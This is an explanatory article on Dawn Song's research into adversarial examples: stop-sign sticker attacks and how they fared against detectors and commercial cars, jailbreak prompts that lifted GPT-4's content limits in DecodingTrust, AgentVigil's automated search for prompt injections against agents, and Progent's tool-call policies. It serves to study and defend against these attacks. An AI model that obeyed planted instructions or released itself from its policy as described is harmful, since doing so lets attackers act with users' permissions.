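# Dawn Song's research on adversarial attacks and its bearing on AI safety

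## What is an adversarial example, and why is it hard to defend against?

Dawn Song is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Schmidt Sciences' profile *Dawn Song* lists AI safety and security, deep learning, privacy and decentralization technology among her interests. Since about 2016, her group and its collaborators at other universities have studied how attackers make machine-learning systems fail. She also co-directs the multidisciplinary Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI), whose research areas include AI agents, AI safety and security, and AI for cybersecurity, according to a UC Berkeley (2025) job notice.

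Much of this work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong, usually while a person still reads them correctly. The alteration is called a perturbation. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A classifier had correctly labelled a photograph a panda. After the researchers changed the photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The problem is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) traces it back through earlier attacks on email spam filters.

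### Finding the perturbation

An attacker can treat the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, who went on to adapt the method to stickers on a stop sign, start from this form:

minimise over δ:  λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

Here x is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and δ is the perturbation, a matching list of changes to those values. The classifier is f, so f(x + δ) is its prediction for the altered image. y* is the label the attacker wants the classifier to give, such as "speed limit 45" for a picture of a stop sign. The loss J measures how far the prediction is from y*, and ‖δ‖ measures the overall size of the change. The attacker sets λ to control how much keeping the change small matters relative to fooling the classifier.

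The attacker solves this problem with gradient descent, the same method used to train the network, but adjusts the image's pixels while keeping the network's parameters fixed. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the total loss, then nudges the pixels in the direction that lowers it. This is a targeted attack because it aims for one particular wrong answer. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, so the attacker replaces the second term with one that pushes the prediction away from the correct label.

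A toy classifier shows how changes too small to see can add up. It takes 10,000 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, and sums the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". Suppose a cat picture scores +60. The attacker lowers every pixel with weight +1 by 0.01 and raises every pixel with weight −1 by 0.01. Each pixel now contributes 0.01 less, so the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, to −40, and the answer changes to "dog". The change to each pixel isn't visible, because 0.01 is between two and three of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image.

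Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect here, because most of the changes would cancel. If a coin toss decided the direction of each pixel's change, the score would typically move by about 1. A classifier can therefore withstand ordinary noise and still fail badly against an attacker who knows which direction to change each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues give the effect of such an attack as εmn, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels, so the effect grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. When they attacked a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much larger ε of 0.25, but the digits were still readable.

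They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason: they are too close to linear. That claim has not held up so well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found more bends in the network's response along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic in the toy case is sound for high-dimensional inputs, but it doesn't settle what goes wrong inside a deep network.

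### Attacking a model from outside

The attacker needs the model's parameters to compute that gradient. An attack with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack, and one without access to its internals is called a black-box attack. Researchers often assume the white-box case even when it seems to overestimate what the attacker knows. Eykholt and colleagues did so because someone might reverse-engineer a car's model, and because future defences should be tested against the strongest attacker.

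In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) sort black-box attacks by what the attacker can see. Some attackers query the model and read its scores, while others see only the final label. A third group builds the adversarial example without any contact with the target model, using a surrogate, which is a different model they have. These attackers rely on transfer, which occurs when an attack built on one model also succeeds against another.

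In 2016, Yanpei Liu, Xinyun Chen, Chang Liu and Song published *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, the first extensive study of transfer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used five networks (three sizes of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each photograph, they chose by hand a target label far from the correct one.

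Untargeted attacks transferred easily between networks. When the team optimised images to fool one network, each of the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. Targeted attacks rarely transferred, and a second network gave the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time.

Geometry explains some of the difference. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space that a classifier divides into regions, one for each label. An untargeted attack only has to leave the correct region, and when Liu and colleagues plotted a slice of this space around one photograph, the border of that region was in nearly the same place for all five networks. A targeted attack has to reach one particular region, and the networks' regions differed farther from the original photograph. The gradients of different networks were also nearly perpendicular to one another, which is evidence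 against Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that attacks transfer because different models learn similar weights.

Liu and colleagues got around this by attacking several networks at once. They searched for a perturbation that raised the average probability four networks gave to the target label, then tested it on a fifth network that they had not used in the search. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network raises the average less than one that works on all four, so the search tends to find weaknesses the four share, which the fifth is more likely to have too. The fifth network now gave the attacker's label for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network they had left out.

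The typical change per pixel in these perturbations was about 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with about 23 in the single-network attacks, and was about twelve times the shift in the toy example. Extra distortion alone does not explain the gain, because increasing distortion in the single-network attacks had not helped the target labels transfer.

The team then sent images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, knowing nothing about its model or training data. Of 100 targeted images built on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to their true content, compared with 76% for images built on an ensemble of four networks. Only 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images received a label close to the one the attacker wanted. The researchers judged closeness by eye, because Clarifai used its own vocabulary. Clarifai labelled one picture of a rosehip, whose target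 was "stupa" (a Buddhist shrine), as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

Those percentages are for a service and a set of networks from 2016. Wang and colleagues still count attacks on several models as one of six standard families of transfer attack. In their benchmark, transfer can be very uneven. A basic untargeted attack on a ResNet-50 network succeeded 99.6% of the time on that network, 36.5% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on a vision transformer, a newer kind of architecture. A more recent method, GRA, raised the last two figures to 84.6% and 46.3%.

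### Why combined defences failed

Researchers proposed many defences, and many of these appeared very effective in their inventors' own tests. Those tests often used a static attacker, who runs standard attacks and doesn't know that a defence is there. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, a Berkeley team that included Nicholas Carlini and Song, asked whether several weak defences might add up to a strong one. They tested three combinations:

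- Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy. If the three predictions differ too much, the system flags the image. Its inventors had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against a static attacker.
- "Specialists+1" adds to one general classifier a set of specialists, each trained on a subset of the labels. Disagreement among them lowers confidence, and the system can reject the image.
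- The last combination joined three detectors that different teams had designed independently. An alarm from any one of them was enough to reject an image.

For each test, the team drew 100 random images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), dropped any that the classifier already got wrong, and attacked the rest with full knowledge of the model and defence. They used the optimisation described above, with the defence written into the objective. Against the specialists, for example, they summed the loss over every classifier that could vote for the target label, so that the search pushed all of them towards the same wrong answer. Colour reduction was harder to attack this way because rounding wipes out the gradient. The team therefore ran the search without the rounding step, checked at each iteration whether the rounded image fooled the classifier, and restarted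 from new random points.

Feature squeezing and the specialists failed on every image, and the attack also got past the three detectors combined. However, the defences forced larger perturbations. The table gives the average distortion, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

| Combined defence | Images | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
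| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

He and colleagues call all of these distortions small. That is fair for the photographs, because 0.601 spread over a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.01 per value, the same as in the toy example. On the digits, 4.76 is roughly 0.17 per pixel, which a person would probably notice, so the defence did hinder the attacker somewhat there. But combining the components added little. On CIFAR-10, beating the whole feature-squeezing system took less distortion than beating colour reduction alone.

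One explanation is that adversarial examples transfer between detectors. Images built to evade one of the three detectors also evaded a second 92% of the time and the third 51% of the time. Images built against a different one of the three evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. Still, the detectors plainly shared weaknesses, so combining them added less protection than one might expect from three detectors.

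In *ATHENA* (2020), Ying Meng and colleagues challenged this conclusion, arguing that two or three weak defences are too few but that many diverse ones can complement one another. They trained many classifiers, each on a differently transformed copy of the data, and combined their predictions. The result from He and colleagues doesn't rule this out. Still, having many classifiers is not enough by itself, since the specialists defence already had 21 for ten digits.

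Adversarial examples are hard to defend against because a defense has to pass a more demanding kind of test. In *AI and Security in Cyber Physical Systems*, a slide deck from August 2017, Song distinguished regression testing, which checks a system on normal inputs, from security testing, which checks it on inputs chosen to break it. A defender can pass regression testing by doing well on average, but passing security testing requires withstanding the worst input anyone can find. The attacker searches for that input after the defender has committed to a design.

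Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, judged adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, to be the most effective defence at the time. Goodfellow and colleagues had used it to cut one network's error rate on their own fast attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that other researchers later showed that some of the apparent protection came from hiding useful gradients from attackers, and that different attacks got around it. Researchers broke several defences in much the same way soon after a leading 2018 conference accepted them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, acknowledge that even robustness to small perturbations of images remains largely unsolved, and they think the problem is worse for language models.

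### From pixels to instructions

A jailbreak is a prompt that an attacker, in this case the user, uses to get a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Other attacks target agents, which are language models that are connected to tools and memory and take actions in several steps. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent obeys them instead of its user, who is usually the victim.

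Both resemble the altered panda in that an attacker searches for an input that causes a failure. The lesson about adaptive attackers also applies. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences for language models and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists jailbreaks among the especially serious failures of current models.

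Searching for a jailbreak differs from searching for an adversarial image. The limit on ‖δ‖ keeps an altered image close to the original, because a classifier that answers "dog" after an attacker replaces a cat with a dog has made no mistake. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to. If a model should never give out certain instructions, any text that extracts them counts, whether it is a role-play, a long conversation or a string of gibberish. Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't shift a word by 0.01, and gradients are a poor guide. Rando and colleagues note that people still find better attacks by hand than automated methods do.

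Success is also harder to define for attacks on language models, because people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, whereas an image classifier's mistakes are usually clear. Some researchers think jailbreaks should nonetheless be easier to defend against, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier must label every image correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can break a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers.

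An injected instruction can make an agent take a harmful action, such as sending an email, deleting a file or passing private data to a stranger. This kind of failure is often easier to verify than a harmful answer, since a check can show whether the email was sent, but by then the agent has already acted with the user's permissions.

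## How did stickers make a classifier misread a stop sign, and would they fool a real car?

An attacker usually can't edit the images a car's camera records, but can change the objects in front of it. In 2017, researchers at the University of Michigan, the University of Washington, Berkeley, Samsung Research America and Stony Brook University tried this on stop signs. Kevin Eykholt of Michigan and Ivan Evtimov of Washington were joint lead authors, and Song was one of the nine authors.

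Attacks designed for image files tend not to work outdoors. An ordinary perturbation fits one photograph, pixel by pixel. As a car approaches, the sign grows in the frame, tilts and passes through different light, so the pattern lands on different pixels each time. In the toy cat-and-dog classifier, sliding the perturbation sideways by one pixel would pair each change with the wrong weight. Unless neighbouring weights matched, the perturbation would do little more than random noise. Eykholt and colleagues also note that a camera may not pick up very small changes, that printers can't reproduce every colour, and that ordinary attacks alter the background, which an attacker on a street doesn't control.

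### Designing the stickers

The team's algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), starts from the basic formula for a targeted attack and adds something for each of these problems:

minimise over δ:  λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

As before, f is the classifier, y* the attacker's chosen label and J the loss. A set of images xᵢ of the same kind of sign replaces the single image x. The team photographed signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then edited the photos by computer to make more, cropping at random, changing the brightness and distorting the shape. Tᵢ adjusts the perturbation to match the sign in each image, so if the sign is tilted, the perturbation tilts too.

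The attack searches for one δ that lowers the average loss over all these images, much as the ensemble attack by Liu and colleagues averaged over networks.

M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the image. Multiplying δ by M erases every change outside the part of the sign the attacker has picked. The team shaped some masks like graffiti or abstract art, hoping that people would take the stickers for ordinary vandalism.

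The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer can't make. For each colour in the perturbation, the algorithm multiplies together that colour's distances from all the printable colours. It then adds up the products for all the colours. A colour that exactly matches a printable one adds no penalty, because one of its distances is zero, which makes its product zero.

To decide where the stickers should go, the team ran the search twice. On the first pass, the mask covered the whole sign, and the algorithm measured the size of the change by adding up the absolute changes to the pixels. That measure favours a few concentrated changes over many small ones, so the result showed which parts of the sign the classifier was most sensitive to. The researchers then drew a smaller mask over those parts and ran the search again with a measure based on squared changes. Finally, they printed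 the result, cut it out and stuck it on the sign.

### Results in the lab and from a car

The team built two classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN recognised 17 common American road signs and was 91% accurate on its test images. GTSRB-CNN was trained on a German set of signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate.

In the lab test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the attacker's chosen label and correctly read an unaltered sign from the same position. For the road test, they mounted a smartphone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The attacker's chosen label was "speed limit 45" for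 the LISA-CNN classifier and "speed limit 80" for the GTSRB-CNN classifier.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Lab | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.67% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti-like stickers failed to produce the target label in five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign. Some of the successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with abstract stickers a 37% probability of being "speed limit 45" and a 31% probability of being "stop". The method also worked on other objects and on a network the team hadn't built. A single sticker made Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, label a microwave oven a phone in nine positions out of ten.

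The Science Museum in London asked to show the stop sign in its exhibition "Driverless: Who is in Control?", according to the UW Security and Privacy Lab's *See our work on Adversarial Machine Learning at the Science Museum* (2019). The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *US Stop Sign with adversarial examples*, describes alterations meant to "confuse the computer within an autonomous vehicle".

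That was more than the 2017 experiments had shown. The team had full access to both road-sign classifiers and called it "an open question" whether RP2 would work without that access. They had also cropped every image to the sign by hand, to match the pictures used to design the attack. When they cropped the images partly at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers caused the intended misreading 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Counting any wrong answer, intended or not, LISA-CNN still misread the sign 90% of the time and GTSRB-CNN 100%.

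### The dispute over detectors

A classifier only labels the picture it receives. A car's camera records a whole street, so the car needs a detector, which finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two popular detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's images and videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

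Lu and colleagues thought the cropping explained much of the original result. Cutting closely around a sign and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the stickers had to withstand. Detectors don't place their boxes that precisely, so the pattern shifts within the box. Detectors may also use the sign's surroundings as evidence. YOLO bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, which probably gives an attacker more to change.

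The test didn't separate these effects from a failure to transfer. The RP2 team had designed the stickers for other networks, and targeted attacks often fail on networks they weren't designed for, even when both are ordinary classifiers. But the sceptics had also designed signs against YOLO itself for *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), and the printed versions still had little effect on it. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, not that detectors were immune.

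But within months, in December 2017, three of the four sceptics published an attack of their own. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) printed three altered stop signs and filmed them from a passing car. Two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, which had a much more extreme pattern, went undetected in the video they showed, though they thought poor contrast with a tree behind it might have helped.

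Most of the RP2 team replied with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), which extended the attack to make a detector miss the stop sign instead of misreading it as a speed limit sign. YOLO v2 divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so the attack had to work on 1,805 boxes at once. It lowered the highest "stop sign" probability in any box until that probability fell below the detector's threshold. Early versions failed as soon as the sign changed position, so the algorithm also moved and rotated the sign at random within the scene at each round. The researchers replaced the size penalty with one that favoured smooth patterns, because fine detail was lost at a distance.

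The team started filming the signs from 30 feet away and stopped when the signs left the frame. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. The team designed the patterns for YOLO, so the Faster R-CNN figures measure how well the attack transfers to another detector.

| | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
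| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Physical attacks on detectors were possible, but the sceptics were right that detectors are harder to fool. The stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in fewer than one outdoor frame in five. The test also covered only a short approach, since a car at 25 mph travels 30 feet in less than a second. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that they had attacked a detector alone, not a car's full control system. They expected a real system to act on the majority of its predictions, in which case missing the sign in 63.5% of frames would be enough to fool it.

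### Why not knock the sign over?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned why an attacker would use adversarial stickers. Their co-authors included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to start the field with an adversarial image of a panda. An attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work from every angle, in any light and on every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions never had the sign they should have, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

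They also concluded that a defence may make a car less safe if it makes the classifier more robust to tiny malicious changes but worse at reading ordinary signs.

The RP2 team argued that stickers would escape attention because people ignore graffiti. Drivers would notice a missing stop sign and someone would probably replace it, while a sign with a few stickers might stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less obvious attack can be more useful because it is deniable and lasts longer, but they don't think attackers are limited to such attacks. Their objection seems right for someone planning to cause a crash at one junction, because removing the sign is cheaper and more reliable. It matters less for the RP2 team's stated aim of helping researchers build more robust vision models, because a sticker can expose a weakness in a model even if no criminal would use it.

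### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed limit signs in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2025. They tested four of these five cars: the 2023 models of the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They didn't disclose which four they tested, or which result belonged to which car.

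The researchers recreated RP2 and two later attacks that hide signs, SIB and FTE, and built each one separately on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, with one car able to read both. That made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, and counted the attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when it should have.

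Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time, and the other two hid the stop sign from the same car every time. One of those two was RP2 built on Faster R-CNN. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. UC Irvine (2025) announced the study as a demonstration of how cheap and easy sticker attacks are, which is hard to reconcile with 28 failures. Three runs can't rule out an occasional success, though, because an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

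Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the gap. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. These cars needed only one clear detection, whereas the RP2 team had expected a majority vote over frames.

This makes hiding a sign much harder and faking one much easier. Suppose a car's approach has five stretches, each long enough for it to register a sign, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each. Hiding a sign requires success in all five stretches, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Faking a sign requires success in at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Averaging the attack's success over frames would give 50% in both cases.

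When the researchers tested RP2 against YOLO v2, with full access to the model, it hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It worked in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that stores earlier detections would miss the sign only if the attack worked throughout the approach, which they estimated would happen 6.6% of the time. They multiplied the success rates for successive stretches of the approach, so the estimate could be too low if an attack that works in one stretch is more likely to work in the next.

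Remembering signs can't fully explain why attacks failed. The car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car the attacks fooled did remember signs. Some of the attacks probably failed to transfer to the cars' systems.

Sign classifiers are still not robust. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested RP2 patches on a real "speed limit 35" sign, using four networks at four distances of up to about 4.6 metres. The undefended networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and a new training method raised this to 12. The attack was not adaptive, because the patches were generated using fixed models rather than the networks being tested.

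Fake signs have done better against commercial cars, as the memory effect would predict. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or logos but register as road signs to a car. They drove two production cars from leading brands past the pictures ten times in each set-up. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the team's fake stop sign was real, compared with 90% for a genuine one. This partly answers the objection from Gilmer and colleagues, since putting a bag over a real sign can't make a car detect a sign that human drivers don't see.

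Both studies of commercial cars recorded what appeared on a display, not whether the car braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three rival attacks never did. A wrong detection doesn't always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail still had no effect on the complete system, which also included tracking, planning and control.

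## How well do language models and agents withstand attack, and what protects them?

An attacker only has to get text in front of a language model, and the attack doesn't have to survive printing, distance or changing light. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study by nineteen researchers, led from the University of Illinois and including Song, compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight areas: toxicity, stereotype bias, adversarial robustness, robustness to unfamiliar kinds of text, robustness to misleading worked examples in the prompt, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a retrospective on a workshop series about trustworthy language technology, describes it as one of the first holistic evaluations of proprietary models.

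In the toxicity tests, the team had each model continue 1,200 harmless sentence openings and 1,200 that tend to draw toxic continuations, 25 times each. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of every continuation from 0 to 1. In the benign condition, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) described the model only as a helpful assistant. In the adversarial condition, the team added lines that released the model from OpenAI's content policy and encouraged offensive language.

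The table gives the average score of the worst of the 25 continuations, and the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

| Model and system prompt | Harmless openings: worst score | Harmless openings: any toxic | Toxic openings: worst score | Toxic openings: any toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, benign | 0.13 | 1.2% | 0.37 | 32% |
| GPT-4, benign | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.38 | 31% |
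| GPT-3.5, adversarial | 0.76 | 99% | 0.86 | 98% |
| GPT-4, adversarial | 0.91 | 100% | 0.94 | 100% |

On harmless openings, GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 with the benign prompt and worse with the adversarial one. The largest version of the older GPT-3, which had no training in following instructions or refusing requests, produced something toxic for 31% of these openings. With the adversarial prompt, which was only a few lines long, both newer models produced something toxic more often than that.

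Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was easier to mislead because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. They didn't test that explanation directly, but most of their other results fit it. GPT-4 agreed with stereotypes more often than GPT-3.5 when the system prompt told it to, and jailbreaks distorted its moral judgements more. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the standard benchmark, where the attacks changed wording instead of giving orders. But it was still vulnerable. On a task that involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing, one attack built on Alpaca, a small open model, transferred to GPT-4 89.2% of the time.

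### Searching for injections automatically

Outsiders can write the emails, reviews and web pages that an agent reads, though they usually can't write the model's system prompt. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for text to plant in these sources. The researchers, from Berkeley, Washington University in St. Louis and UC Santa Barbara, adapted fuzzing, in which testers feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to find ones that break it. Their attacker knows nothing about the model or the agent's design and learns only whether each attempt worked, for example by checking whether a stolen email arrived.

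AgentVigil has no gradient to follow and gets only yes-or-no feedback, so its search could easily become random guessing. To avoid this, it starts from templates taken from earlier research and other sources, with blanks for the user's task and the attacker's goal. In each round, it picks a promising template and has a small language model shorten, expand, rephrase or imitate it, or combine it with another. It then tries the new version on a range of tasks.

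A template's score is the share of tasks on which it succeeds, plus a bonus for any task on which no earlier template had succeeded. Without the bonus, the search would tend to keep refining templates that work on the same easy tasks. When choosing which template to modify next, the program weighs this score against how often it has already explored that line of templates, so that it also tries lines it has explored less.

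The team tested AgentVigil on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles banking, workplace messages, travel and office work, while VWA-adv consists of visual tasks for web agents. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the agent's model, AgentVigil's attacks succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 38% for the benchmark's own hand-written attacks. On VWA-adv, with GPT-4o, the rates were 70% and 36%. The starting templates alone reached 63% on AgentDojo and 54% on VWA-adv, so most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the templates rather than the search.

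The researchers then tried the five best templates on tasks they hadn't used in the search, and on other models.

| Model | AgentDojo, hand-written | AgentDojo, AgentVigil | VWA-adv, hand-written | VWA-adv, AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% | 29% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% | 44% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% | 51% | 42% |
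| Gemini 2 Flash (experimental) | not tested | not tested | 50% | 67% |

The attacks transferred well to new tasks but unevenly to new models, much as adversarial images did. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded less often than the hand-written attacks on both benchmarks. The model looked very robust on AgentDojo but quite weak on VWA-adv, so an attack success rate from one benchmark is limited evidence of how robust a model is in general.

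Simple defences reduced AgentVigil's success rate against o3-mini on AgentDojo, which was 71% without them. Repeating the user's request after every tool call cut it to 12%, a detector cut it to 25%, and putting special markers around outside text cut it only to 49%. The team had developed the attacks against an undefended agent, though, so an attacker who adapted to the defences would probably succeed more often.

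AgentPoison (2024), which Song co-wrote, attacks an agent by poisoning its memory or the knowledge base it consults. According to Wang and colleagues, the method relies on gradients and requires white-box access to the components it attacks.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Another approach is to assume that some injections will get through and limit the damage. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), a team from Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara and the National University of Singapore that again included Song, did this in *Progent* by applying least privilege to an agent's tool calls, which means allowing only the calls its task needs. A tool call has a name, such as "send money", and arguments, such as the recipient and the amount. An agent acts on the outside world only through these calls, and ordinary software can check them far more easily than it can check the model's reasoning.

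A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum value, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. Before a call runs, Progent checks it against that tool's "forbid" rules, then its "allow" rules, and blocks it if no rule matches. When a call is blocked, the agent normally gets an error message explaining why and can carry on with the user's task. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

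Suppose a customer lets an agent pay bills under a rule that it may send money only to the landlord or the electricity company. The agent opens an electricity bill in which an attacker has planted an order to send £500 to a stranger. Even if the agent obeys, Progent blocks the payment because the rule doesn't allow that recipient, however convincing the planted text was.

But if the planted text changes the amount, and the agent tries to pay the electricity company £800 instead of £80, the payment goes through because the recipient is on the list and no rule limits amounts. A cap of £100 would stop that payment but not one of £85. Progent also can't stop the agent from falsely telling the customer that the rent is overdue, because that involves no tool call. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't cover attacks on text answers or attacks that stay within the permissions the task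 requires.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with a benchmark called AgentPI. Progent cut attack success to almost zero when the planted text was an instruction to use an unauthorised tool. It had little effect on attack success when the text altered a value that the agent was copying into a permitted call, or corrupted a calculation or an if-then decision that the agent had to make before the call.

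### Can an attacker loosen the rules?

People can write Progent's rules, but writing a new policy for every task would be impractical. A language model therefore drafts one from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written or changed. This first policy may be too strict. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email requests, the tools the agent needs depend on the email's contents. Progent lets a model revise the policy during the task to handle such cases.

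In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) criticise Progent for letting a model that reads tool output revise the policy, because hostile text in that output might cause it to relax the rules. Progent first asks the model whether an update is needed without showing it the output, but they point out that the protection still depends on a model filtering out malicious instructions. They recommend having a separate model evaluate policy updates in isolation.

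The latest version of Progent has a stronger safeguard, which their description doesn't mention. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed replacement, Progent accepts P′ automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The old policy, P, must already allow every call that the new policy, P′, allows. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. If it finds one, the change needs approval. In the banking example, adding the stranger to the list would need approval even if the attacker had completely fooled the model.

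This addresses the worry that rules could loosen silently, but the solver can't determine whether a new permission is legitimate, and a careless user might approve payments to the stranger. The customer could guard against that with a fixed rule that forbids payments to anyone not on the list, because Progent applies fixed rules before any that a model writes for the task.

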